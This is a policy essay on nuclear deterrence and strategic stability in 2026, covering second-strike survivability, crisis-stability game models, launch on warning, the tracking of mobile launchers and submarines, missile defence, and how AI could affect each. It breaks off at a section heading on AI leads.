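# Nuclear Deterrence, Crisis Avoidance and Strategic Stability in the Age of AI

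## What deterrence and strategic stability require

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable nuclear retaliation. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and deterrence is the usual reason given for having them. Those states also want to avoid a nuclear war that starts by mistake, in a panic, or because a smaller war escalates. These aims can conflict, because a force that can retaliate within minutes helps deter an attack but could respond just as quickly to a false alarm.

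Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software for tasks that people once thought required human intelligence, can affect both deterrence and strategic stability. Armed forces can use it to search for hidden missiles, interpret attack warnings, brief leaders and fight faster with conventional weapons. Whether these uses make nuclear war more likely depends on how deterrence works, and most deterrence theory was developed decades before this software existed.

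### Retaliation and the second strike

Deterrence by retaliation works when a government considering an attack decides that the damage it would suffer in return outweighs the likely gain. The defender does not have to be able to stop any incoming warheads, but it needs weapons that would still work after the attack, and the attacker has to believe that the defender would use them.

The first requirement is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. The size of an arsenal is a poor guide to it. Britain has about 225 warheads and four missile submarines, and keeps at least one submarine on patrol at all times. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the yearly count for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that the submarine on patrol carries about 40 warheads. An attacker who destroyed every British base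 would still face those 40. Several hundred warheads at two known airfields might deter less, because they would invite a counterforce attack, one meant to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before it can use them.

A secure second-strike capability removes the military reason to strike first, which is to limit the damage to oneself by destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be launched. If those weapons are out of reach, a first strike provokes retaliation and prevents almost none of it. A secure second strike also gives the defender time. A government that trusts its submarines to survive can wait out an ambiguous warning, and a rival who knows this has less reason to fear a hasty launch. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought these calculations so easy that major war between nuclear-armed states was close to impossible. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026)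 sets out his view before arguing that AI undermines it.

Some strategists doubt that having weapons that can survive a first strike is enough to deter an attack. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank, argues that a force able to retaliate massively may still be inadequate if it lacks credible options for a regional war. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, similarly argued in August 2026 that leaders may refuse to use their nuclear options if all of them would bring catastrophe out of all proportion to the dispute (Liang, 2026, *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*). This objection is much stronger for small attacks and attacks on allies than for an all-out attack on the retaliator's own territory, where the attacker would be risking its own cities on the chance that the victim would hold back.

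### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals have no strong incentive to strike first or to race for more arms. It includes crisis stability, in which neither side faces strong pressure to strike first during a confrontation, and arms-race stability, in which neither side expects to gain much from a larger arsenal or to lose much if the other enlarges its own.

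A simple game shows how crisis stability depends on the second strike. Two identical states in a confrontation can each wait or strike. Each number is one state's outcome on an invented scale, where 0 means that the crisis passes and −100 means complete destruction. In the first case, each state can hit the other's weapons.

| Vulnerable forces | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| We wait | 0 | −100 |
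| We strike | −10 | −60 |

Neither state wants a war here. If each were sure that the other would wait, both would wait, since 0 is better than −10. Let *p* be one government's estimate of the chance that its rival is about to strike. Its expected loss is 100*p* if it waits and 10(1 − *p*) + 60*p*, or 10 + 50*p*, if it strikes. Striking is therefore the smaller expected loss once *p* exceeds 0.2. The government knows its rival can make the same calculation, which gives it reason to raise *p*. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

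In the second case both sides have weapons that would survive.

| Survivable forces | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| We wait | 0 | −100 |
| We strike | −95 | −95 |

Striking now means a loss of 95 whatever the rival does, while waiting still means an expected loss of 100*p*. A first strike therefore makes sense only above *p* = 0.95, when the government is almost certain that the rival will attack anyway. The game is crude, since it leaves out allies, limited strikes and leaders who don't weigh expected losses, but it separates two ways a new technology can do harm. Drones and image-recognition software that track mobile launchers (vehicles that carry and fire missiles, and survive by moving and hiding) push the losses in the second table back towards those in the first. A faulty warning raises *p* without changing the losses. Colby described the second kind of danger at the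 same August conference, according to Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026). He said that in a regional war, with very little time to decide, one side could mistake a military move for preparation for a total attack.

Missiles with several independently aimed warheads damage both kinds of stability. Kristensen and Korda note that one such missile can threaten up to ten silos. If each silo holds a missile with three warheads and every shot hits, the attacker destroys thirty warheads with ten. This gives an advantage to the side that strikes first, and a side that fears being struck first will want more missiles or an earlier launch. The same ten warheads are useless against submarines at sea, so a government that relies on submarines has less need to match its rival's new missiles.

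Confidence in the second strike may also affect how recklessly governments use AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, proposes that the surer a state is of its ability to retaliate, the less likely it is to adopt AI in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed. A state that fears losing its weapons or its leaders in the opening minutes has a motive to automate, while a secure state can take the time to test its systems properly. This argument is based on incentives, and the essay acknowledges that there is little evidence so far of what militaries will do. The argument is consistent with the game, where the first table describes a state with this fear.

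### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always work when the legitimate leader orders their use, even during an attack, and must never go off otherwise, whether through accident, theft, a rogue officer or a false alarm. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this pair of demands the always/never dilemma.

Governments usually pursue "always" by keeping missiles on alert, maintaining spare command posts, and giving commanders authority in advance in case the capital is destroyed (pre-delegation). For "never", they use locks that need a code, rules that two people must act together, and storage of warheads away from missiles. China has long been near the "never" end. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that it still keeps nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers. They think Xi Jinping's purge of Rocket Force officers makes a peacetime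 handover of warheads to the military unlikely. This separation means that an attack on the storage sites could leave China with launchers but few warheads to fire. The United States and Russia are nearer the "always" end and own nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on ballistic missiles at high alert.

Measures for "always" can hurt "never", as another example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an attack would destroy any given command post with probability one half. If only one post can order retaliation, the chance that the order gets out is 50 per cent. If ten posts can each give the order alone, the chance is 99.9 per cent. But if each post also has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of giving the order wrongly, having ten posts instead of one raises the yearly chance of a wrongful order to about one in a hundred.

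However, careful design can greatly strengthen "never" while weakening "always" only slightly. If any two of the ten posts must agree, the chance that enough of them survive is still 98.9 per cent, while the chance that two go wrong in the same year falls to about one in 22,000.

That result assumes the posts fail independently, and in a crisis they might not. Every post may receive the same false warning, as Soviet officers could have in 1983, when their early-warning system showed a US attack that did not exist. Shared software raises the same problem, because ten posts running the same model may be no better than one at catching an error.

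High alert also undermines "never" by leaving less time to discover a mistake before launch. If a missile takes a day to prepare, its operators have that day to catch the error.

### From the sensor to the crew

The time limits are tightest under launch on warning, which means launching after sensors report an attack but before its warheads arrive. A missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between continents. The sequence below is a rough composite of public accounts, mostly of US practice. The equipment, people and procedures involved make up nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

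| Minutes after launch | What happens | Where AI could enter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Satellites pick up the heat of the rocket, and an alert reaches a command centre | Classifiers that tell a missile launch from other sources of heat |
| 4 to 10 | Ground radars look for the same missiles, and watch officers judge whether the attack is real | Classifiers; prediction tools that estimate targets and what the rival will do next |
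| 10 to 20 | Advisers brief the leader, who decides whether and how to respond | Language models that summarise reports and draft options |
| 20 to 25 | Officers send a coded order, and crews check it and launch | Autonomous vehicles that carry weapons without a crew |
| About 30 | The warheads arrive | |

China appears to be building a similar early-warning system. The Pentagon believes that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. Large radars would then confirm the detection, as in the US and Russian systems, which require detection by two independent methods before anyone authorises a launch. A missile from a submarine close offshore might arrive in 15 minutes or less, which would cut the leader's ten minutes to decide to almost nothing. Submarine crews on patrol face no such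 deadline, because their own weapons would survive the attack.

Classifiers sort data into categories, such as launch or no launch. They learn from examples, and since nobody has a record of real nuclear attacks, developers would have to train them on simulated ones. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* treats this reliance on simulated data as a separate source of error, made worse by automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. A watch officer who has seen the software correctly report no launch many times may not question its output when it is wrong.

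Governments would often use prediction tools before the first minute in the table, to estimate what a rival will do next, for instance whether troop movements and submarine departures add up to preparation for an attack. The data for these tools are also limited. Governments still keep many past near misses secret, as Zatsepina points out, so a tool could give biased advice without its users knowing what was missing. In the game, a prediction tool produces an estimate of *p*, and a government with vulnerable forces may act on an estimate of 0.2.

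Language models could summarize officers' reports for the leader. Few leaders with ten minutes to decide would read the raw reports, so they would probably miss anything the summary left out.

Unarmed autonomous vehicles can follow a rival's launchers for days, and armed ones could deliver nuclear weapons without a crew. In November 2025, Russia launched a submarine meant to carry Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo that it said it had tested the month before. The United States took the opposite approach with its new B-21 bomber. In 2016, the general in charge of the Air Force's nuclear forces wanted a crew on board, mainly because of the plane's nuclear mission.

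Every nuclear-armed state keeps its NC3 secret, so how far any of this has gone is hard to establish. Kristensen and Korda report the working assumption that AI mainly helps with maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and is not used for launch authority, targeting or advice in a crisis. The fourth row of the table, a machine that decides by itself to launch, gets most of the public attention. But Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found this case fairly easy to disavow, even though they have made no formal commitment. The cases in the first three rows affect what a human decision-maker believes, and a promise to keep a person in charge of the launch does not cover them.

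### The situation in 2026

Kristensen and Korda estimate the arsenals of January 2026 as follows. The stockpile consists of warheads available for use, and deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

| State | Deployed | Stockpile | Total with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
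| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

The world's total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old ones. The number of usable warheads grew by about 130 in a year.

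China's arsenal is growing fastest. The Pentagon expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, though it recently reported slower production and no longer repeats an earlier projection of 1,500 by 2035. There are reasons to be cautious about all such numbers. Kristensen and colleagues can reach the Pentagon's current figure only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new silos, and they note that in 1984 US intelligence thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994. The Pentagon's estimate in 2020 was still in the low 200s. Even 1,000 would be about a quarter of either the Russian or the US stockpile. The change in posture may matter more than the count. China now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, and it may have begun to keep a few warheads on missiles in peacetime.

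New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed weapons, and Russia kept to the cap even after suspending its participation, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*. Russia had offered to observe the limits informally for another year, but the United States never formally replied, according to Liang (2026), *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Six days after the treaty expired, Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said that Russia would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did.

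So the numbers need not rise at once, but either side could raise them quickly. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?*, estimates that the two countries could deploy hundreds more weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. Both also planned their modernisation on the assumption that the other would stay under the cap. Without it, the Federation of American Scientists, in *The Aftermath*, expects each to rely on worst-case assumptions about the other. The treaty's expiry also ended the declarations that had given outsiders official data on deployments.

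Governments have mostly responded by strengthening their deterrents, while the year's diplomacy, including the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, produced little. A US review of nuclear forces is set to recommend more limited options, which probably means more short-range, lower-yield weapons. By August officials had not said whether the long-range force would grow. Colby came close to acknowledging that the United States and China are each vulnerable to the other's weapons, which Washington has traditionally refused to concede to Beijing. But the administration is also pursuing Golden Dome, a missile-defence system estimated to cost $1.2 trillion, which is meant to make the United States less vulnerable.

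On 2 March, President Emmanuel Macron announced the first increase in French warheads since 1992 and a doctrine that CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech* (2026) translates as "forward deterrence". France will allow its nuclear-armed jets to deploy temporarily to European allies and will stop disclosing the size of its stockpile.

### Four questions for any measure

A government can ask four questions about a new sensor, missile, piece of software or agreement it is considering. China's apparent move towards launch on warning is a good test case because the answers are mixed.

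Launching missiles before an attack lands improves China's ability to retaliate, because the attacker cannot destroy missiles that have already left their silos. Kristensen and Korda think the purpose is apparently a stronger second strike.

Moving warheads from storage onto missiles that must launch within minutes raises the risk of use by mistake, because a false alarm could then trigger a launch. Safety then depends on the warning satellites and radars and on the people who interpret their data. Requiring two independent kinds of sensor helps, provided they really are independent.

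A Chinese launch-on-warning posture would partly reduce the pressure to strike first, because American planners would gain less from attacking silos that may be empty by the time the warheads arrive. But in a crisis, Chinese leaders would face a deadline that they did not face before, and their rivals would know it.

Strategic stability depends partly on what a rival infers from a state's actions. In November 2025 Beijing restated its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, but senior US officials have said that China's nuclear build-up shows it seeks parity with the United States. Rivals may also mean different things by deterrence. Russian doctrine, as Zatsepina describes it, treats "strategic deterrence" as a continuous activity, in peace and in war, that mixes military and non-military pressure. Russian officers could intend a step as deterrence, and Western officers who think of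 deterrence as a threat held in reserve could read it as the start of an attack.

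## Keeping retaliatory forces able to survive a first strike

Governments protect nuclear weapons from a first strike by hardening them, hiding them, or owning so many that some would survive. A silo is a reinforced underground tube that only a very close explosion will destroy. Mobile launchers and submarines are fairly easy to destroy, but an attacker has to find them first.

Silos have lost much of their protection. Lieber and Press, in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), argue that accurate weapons and better sensors have made disarming strikes possible again, with silos as their best evidence. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that a warhead from a US submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and would have about a 90 per cent chance today. At those odds, firing one warhead at each of 200 silos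 in 1985 would have left about 182 intact. Firing two at each silo today would leave about two, if each warhead's chance of success is independent of the others. The improvement came from better missile guidance and submarine navigation, and AI contributed little.

China has been building more missile silos, about 350 of them by the 2030s. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* reran a model that the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang developed in 2020 and found that China should expect none of its present silos to survive an American nuclear strike. Even if China fills the new silos over the next decade, only two or three of the missiles in them would survive. Silos still force an attacker to use hundreds of warheads, and their owner can try to launch before those warheads land, though it would have to decide very quickly. To have missiles that can survive an attack, a government has to rely mainly on hiding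 them.

### What an attacker has to do

To destroy a hidden weapon, an attacker must detect an object, identify it as a launcher or a missile submarine, track it as it moves, pass its location to someone who can fire, and strike before it moves too far from that location. The attacker must do this for nearly every weapon at about the same time, because the first explosions warn the crews of the rest.

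| Step | What AI can speed up | What still limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Searching satellite images and sonar recordings for faint signs | Cloud, trees and hills; gaps in satellite coverage; seawater, which blocks radar; noise in the ocean |
| Identify | Matching an object to known shapes, movements or sounds | Decoys; missile submarines that sound like other submarines |
| Track | Combining data from many sensors and predicting routes | The number of sensors within range; the battery life of drones |
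| Pass on the location | Choosing a weapon and preparing the message | Jamming; slow communication under water; the time people take to approve a strike |
| Strike | Dividing warheads among many targets | Missile flight time; the number of warheads |

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argued in a March 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that AI helps most with identifying launchers on land. The United States probably collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. It also has many pictures of the vehicles it is looking for, because China parades them through Beijing. A launcher classifier can therefore learn from real examples, unlike a classifier for early warning.

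### Finding mobile launchers

To illustrate the effect of faster tracking, suppose a launcher drives at 40 km/h in an unknown direction from where a satellite last detected it. After *t* hours it could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 40*t* km. Suppose also that one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 km, an area of about 28 square km.

| Minutes from last sighting to impact | Radius of the circle | Area | Warheads needed |
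|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 km | 1,260 sq km | 44 |
| 15 | 10 km | 314 sq km | 11 |
| 10 | 6.7 km | 140 sq km | 5 |

The number of warheads grows with the square of the delay. Against 100 launchers, a delay of 30 minutes would require about 4,400 warheads, two and a half times what the United States has deployed. A delay of 10 minutes would require about 500, which it could afford. (The real numbers would be somewhat higher, since circles have to overlap to leave no gaps.)

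AI can shorten only part of this delay. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) assumed that an American submarine's missile takes 14 minutes to fly 4,000 km. If analysts and commanders take another 16 minutes, the total is 30 minutes and the attacker needs 44 warheads per launcher. Software that cut those 16 minutes to one would reduce the number to 11. Even instant analysis would leave the 14-minute flight, and the attacker would still need about 10 warheads per launcher. To cut the flight to 10 minutes, the submarine would have to fire from about 2,000 km away on an unusually low path. Drones circling above the launchers could avoid the long flight, but they would have to survive for hours over the rival's territory.

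Li's own estimate is more detailed because it assumes that launchers this heavy mostly keep to roads. With a kill radius of 2.875 km, an attacker would need 8 warheads to destroy a launcher moving at 40 km/h where road density is average for China, or 16 where roads are very dense. The range is 2 to 4 warheads at 20 km/h and 40 to 80 at 90 km/h, a speed that is hard for such a heavy vehicle. Li concluded that moving would not protect a force of 20 launchers if the United States knew their starting positions, since a few hundred warheads would probably destroy them all. China would therefore have to keep the United States from learning those positions.

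Li thought this quite feasible. The United States was then planning 21 radar satellites, each of which could watch a given spot for about 13 minutes before the next took over. Such a radar detects a moving vehicle by the slight change its motion causes in the frequency of the reflected wave, so a launcher that stops or crawls can't be distinguished from the stationary objects around it. The satellite would also have a clear view only about a quarter of the time on a street lined with three-storey buildings, and almost never on a road with trees on both sides. A crew therefore has to choose between driving fast, which forces the attacker to spread its warheads over a wider area, and driving slowly, which makes the launcher harder for radar to find.

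MacDonald reached a similar conclusion in a later simulation, *Hide and Seek* (2021), which modelled radar satellites together with the attack they would support. Tracking launchers would take 50 or more satellites and a few hundred billion dollars, while the countermeasures were cheap or already available. But the cost may not protect launchers for long. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) expects AI-assisted engineering to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, at least for a country with a large lead in AI. The satellites would then cost a few tens of billions of dollars, roughly a year's spending on Golden Dome. The countermeasures still matter more than the price, because cheaper satellites would be no better at detecting a launcher in a tunnel.

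Models have limits, and there are few real cases. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Israel did much better against Iran in 2025. It claims to have destroyed 120 launchers, about a third of Iran's force, and Iranian salvos shrank from 150 missiles in the first two waves to tens in later ones. CSIS treats this as a closer guide to a nuclear first strike than the Iraqi case, because Israel had much more at stake and had prepared for years, including by smuggling drones into Iran. But a disarming nuclear strike that left two thirds of the launchers would be a catastrophic failure.

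China's launchers are probably in more danger than Li's argument suggests. CSIS calculates that very few would survive a surprise attack, mainly because they spend peacetime in garrisons whose locations the United States knows. More would survive if China first dispersed them to underground sites, but by the 2030s an American strike could still reduce even a much larger force to at most 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads. CSIS doubts that the United States could exploit this, because it would have to keep perhaps half of its deployed warheads in reserve against Russia and might already be running low on conventional missiles in a war with China.

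### Finding submarines

The ocean is much harder to search than a road network. Submarines can stay submerged for months, and radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies rely mainly on sound. But missile submarines have not always been safe. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) describes how the US Navy followed Soviet missile submarines in the late 1960s and the 1970s. The submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within range of the United States. American microphones on the seabed picked up their noise from hundreds of miles away, and quiet attack submarines then trailed them, sometimes for an entire patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with the ones they were trailing.

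Prominent experts had called it inconceivable to trail a whole fleet this way. Long and Green find a similar mistake in the 1950s, when many analysts at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, assumed that the United States could not find Soviet air bases, although military intelligence was already locating them. Outsiders who call a force safe may not know what the other side can do. Long and Green show that American intelligence was much better than most analysts believed, but they take no position on whether a first strike would have worked.

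Modern submarine hunters use probability to combine weak clues. Finabel (2026), a research body for European land forces, describes a method called Bayesian search, in which software simulates many possible routes for a submarine, assigns each a probability, and updates it as signals arrive. A search that finds nothing also changes the probabilities. Suppose the submarine is equally likely to be in either of two areas, and a search of the first would find it 80 per cent of the time if it were there. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the submarine is in the first area falls from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent (0.1 ÷ 0.6). AI could test more routes and update their probabilities faster. But passive sonar, which only listens, cannot reliably tell a missile submarine from any other kind, so the hunters may spend days closing in on the wrong boat.

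The most recent study of technologies that might expose submarines, Sanchez's *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (2026), concludes that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and only gradually. It considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick's *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025) explains that better algorithms help only to a limited extent because software that responds to fainter sounds also produces more false alarms. The sea also carries sound unevenly, so no setting can eliminate both missed submarines and false alarms. The US Navy had 50 attack submarines to investigate such alarms in 2022, down from 96 in 1985. Climate change may make the search harder. EHN's *Warming oceans could help submarines hide better from sonar detection* reports that NATO scientists' models suggest warmer surface water could sharply shorten sonar range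 in the North Atlantic and the western Pacific.

Pimpale is more worried. A large constellation of satellites could look for the faint wakes that submarines leave on the surface, and lasers could detect boats up to 200 metres down in clear weather. These sightings would be brief, so underwater drones would have to track the submarines afterwards. Better AI could let drones operate without a crew's guidance, but Michael Horowitz points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that small drones have little power and cannot easily send messages through water. A drone that has to surface to report a submarine may lose it. Pimpale's scenario also conflicts with Sanchez's finding that sonar processing is the only real improvement. The sceptics have the stronger case for submarines in the open ocean.

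China's submarines are less secure. CSIS describes China's current missile submarines as far noisier than American or Russian ones. It expects that in a crisis they would have to stay in defended waters near home, from which even their newest missile cannot reach most of the United States. Stefanick expects technology to help China and Russia protect such waters, because sensors, mines and drones are much easier to install and maintain near one's own coast than near a rival's. That would keep the submarines safe, but China also needs missiles that can reach their targets from there.

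### The odds of destroying everything

An attacker with a good chance of destroying each launcher can still have almost no chance of destroying them all, for example if there are 100 launchers and the attack on each one succeeds or fails independently of the rest.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number left | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
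| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% |

If an attacker's chance of destroying each of 100 launchers rises from 0.9 to 0.99, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of destroying all of them rises about 14,000-fold, to 37 per cent. Gradual progress in tracking could therefore matter quite suddenly. Those are still terrible odds for a planned attack, since there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one nuclear missile is left to fire back.

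These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the attacker has secretly entered the network through which all the launchers report their positions. If it has, it destroys each launcher with probability 0.999; if not, with probability 0.9 as before. Each launcher's overall chance of destruction rises only from 0.9 to 0.91, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.003 per cent to about 9 per cent. If survival were independent, a 0.91 chance of destruction for each launcher would raise it only to 0.008 per cent.

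A government should worry more about what its weapons have in common than about a slight weakness in each. Launchers may use the same radio, the same camouflage or the same few garrisons. Submarines may all leave from one port, and only one of them may be at sea. The Australian Naval Institute's *US sea-based nuclear deterrent in a new era* calls the submarine force the most survivable part of the US arsenal and the most brittle, because losing a boat, or contact with it, takes away all its missiles at once. Having different kinds of weapons that depend on different networks gives some protection against losing many weapons to a single failure.

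A single weakness can also affect all of an attacker's strikes at once. Suppose the attacker expects to destroy each of 100 launchers with probability 0.99, but there is a one-in-ten chance that a new kind of camouflage netting fools its image classifier and it destroys only half of them. Its chance of destroying all 100 falls only from 37 to 33 per cent, but it now has a one-in-ten chance of facing about 50 surviving launchers. No peacetime test can rule that out, because the rival can keep its best netting in storage until a war.

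This uncertainty is central to the sceptics' case. Horowitz argues that an attacker has to keep track of launchers across a large country, get their locations to its forces and hit them before they move, while the other side tries to hide them. So much can go wrong that a leader would probably hesitate to attack. Lalwani doubts that any president would accept without question a claim that an AI system had found every Chinese weapon with complete certainty.

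That is a good argument that a deliberate first strike will remain unattractive, but it is weaker evidence of crisis stability, which also depends on how the defender reacts. A leader who hears that a rival may have a 37 per cent chance of disarming the country may put forces on alert or consider firing first, even if the rival has no intention of attacking. Better tracking could therefore make a crisis more dangerous well before it makes a disarming strike sensible.

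Lieber and Press conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal. They accept that this may cause arms races and lead rivals to keep their weapons in more dangerous ways. But they think arms races are nearly inevitable and restraint would gain little, because the United States will buy the sensors and precise missiles needed for counterforce anyway, for conventional war. They also think counterforce has benefits, such as limiting the damage if deterrence fails. If the sceptics are right about submarines and countermeasures, however, a US counterforce build-up against Russia would bring most of these dangers without making a disarming strike possible. A build-up would be more effective against North Korea, which has far fewer weapons to find.

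### Making weapons harder to destroy

Governments can respond to better tracking in several ways. Some make a crisis safer, and others mainly give rivals a reason to build more.

| Remedy | Effect on crisis stability | Effect on arms racing |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys and camouflage | Good: the attacker has more to watch and hit | Small, unless the rival counts decoys as launchers |
| Dispersal | Good if routine; risky if it starts suddenly in a crisis | Small |
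| More weapons | Good if they are hard to find; poor if they are many warheads in known silos | Large |
| Quieter submarines | Very good: they need no sudden moves and can wait | Moderate: accurate missiles also threaten the rival's silos |
| Uncrewed nuclear platforms | Mixed: they may survive for months but are harder to control | Probably large: rivals may copy them or build new defences |

Decoys are probably the best value. If an attacker needs five warheads for each launcher, it needs 500 to attack 100 launchers. Adding 300 convincing decoys raises that to 2,000, more than the United States has deployed. The decoys do not have to fool a classifier every time, since an attacker who is 90 per cent sure that a truck is a fake may still have to hit it. But they do have to move and give off heat like real launchers, and better software will keep raising that standard.

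Dispersal works well, but it is risky to leave it until a crisis. A rival could see launchers leaving their garrisons as preparation for an attack, and might also decide to strike before the rest get away. China has this problem if, as CSIS calculates, its launchers are reasonably safe only after they have moved. Li proposed moving a few launchers in peacetime, under cloud and without warheads, and hiding them in new places. Rivals would get used to the movement, and a road accident would not involve a nuclear weapon. But China would still depend on its warhead storage sites.

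Building more weapons makes it more likely that some will survive. With 200 launchers instead of the 100 in the calculation above, each still destroyed with probability 0.99, the chance that none survives falls from 37 to 13 per cent. Lieber and Press object to arms reductions for the same reason, since smaller arsenals give an attacker fewer targets. But a rival cannot easily tell whether the extra weapons are meant for retaliation or for a first strike. If CSIS is right that two or three of the missiles in China's silos would survive, for example, the silos have alarmed Washington far more than they have strengthened China's ability to retaliate.

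Quieter submarines avoid most of these problems because they do not have to do anything conspicuous when a crisis begins. The United States has made its next missile submarine the Navy's top shipbuilding priority. But American submarines also carry the warheads that now have a 90 per cent chance of destroying a silo, so a force that makes its owner feel safe can still frighten an adversary. Few navies would choose to buy a less accurate submarine missile, although it would deter an attack on cities almost as well and threaten fewer silos.

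Uncrewed platforms appeal most to states that have few weapons or doubt that their weapons would survive a first strike. Horowitz notes that aircraft or submarines without crews might stay out for months, with fewer returns to vulnerable bases. But nobody on board could notice if something went wrong, and most armed forces do not want to lose control of a nuclear weapon. The role of Russia's Poseidon torpedo would depend on where it was kept. Even at 100 km/h, it would need about two days to travel 5,000 km, so from Russian waters it would be useless for a surprise attack. It would serve as slow and certain retaliation, provided someone could still recall it if the war ended on the first day. If Russia kept it near an American port instead, it could strike with little warning, and US commanders would have a strong reason to hunt it in peacetime.

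### Why missile defence worries a state with few surviving weapons

A missile defence too weak to protect a country from a first strike can still be useful if that country strikes first, because the other state then has to retaliate with only its remaining warheads. Suppose a defence can stop at most 50 warheads. It would hardly matter against an attack with 600, but if a first strike had already reduced those 600 to 30, it might stop them all.

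China is in roughly this position. CSIS notes that an attack with 30 warheads is small enough that supporters of US missile defence want to be able to stop it. If interceptors stopped each warhead independently with probability 0.9, the chance of stopping all 30 would be only 4 per cent, and three would get through on average. The prospect of three warheads hitting American cities would probably still deter a US attack. If the probability were 0.99, the chance of stopping all 30 would be 74 per cent. Chinese planners have to decide now what to build for the 2030s, and they cannot know which probability will be closer to the truth.

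Golden Dome has made this concern more pressing. President Trump ordered the system in January 2025, and Congress identified close to $24 billion for it in the 2026 budget, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*, which supports the system. Plans include orbiting interceptors that would hit missiles soon after launch, before they release warheads and decoys. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) estimate in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* that this would take several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors and initially cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars.

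The defender needs so many interceptors because satellites in low orbit keep moving, and only a few are near any launch site at a given moment. Each interceptor also has to arrive while the missile's engines are still burning. Halving the burn time roughly halves the distance an interceptor can cover and cuts the area it protects to about a quarter, so the defender needs about four times as many. A rival can therefore defeat much of the system by building missiles that burn faster. The interceptors also fall out of orbit and need replacing.

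AI could help predict a missile's path and tell real warheads from decoys. However, it would have to learn the difference by observing tests, and a rival that knows someone is watching can alter its tests to mislead the software. Attack is also cheaper than defence for now. In Pimpale's example, a state that pays $10 million for an interceptor to stop a $1 million missile will lose the arms race, but if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage. Cheaper interceptors would not be enough by themselves, since the attacker can add even cheaper decoys, or use cruise missiles and weapons like Poseidon that interceptors in space cannot stop.

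Stein and colleagues conclude that space-based interceptors would be expensive and easy to get around, but would still push rivals into destabilising responses. Getting around them requires more warheads, decoys or new kinds of weapon, which take years to build, so a cautious government will start early and plan for a defence that works better than its critics expect. Beijing already describes Golden Dome as an attempt to gain "absolute security".

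The United States could defend its weapons without causing the same fear. CSIS suggests short-range interceptors that can protect missile silos but not cities, along with better protection for bombers. Ukraine showed how vulnerable bombers are in 2025, when it attacked Russian airfields with small drones hidden in trucks, by some estimates damaging or destroying up to 70 per cent of Russia's working strategic bombers. Defences like these would help the United States retaliate without stopping Chinese warheads aimed at its cities.

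## Responding to a rival's lead in AI

A country with a large lead in AI could improve its satellites, underwater drones, missiles and interceptors at the same time. Much of the debate about such a lead concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly software that does nearly all mental work, including research, at least as well as skilled people. If one country developed AGI well before a rival, the rival might expect to lose its nuclear deterrent within a few years. It might then consider using force while its deterrent still worked.

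### From better software to a disarming strike

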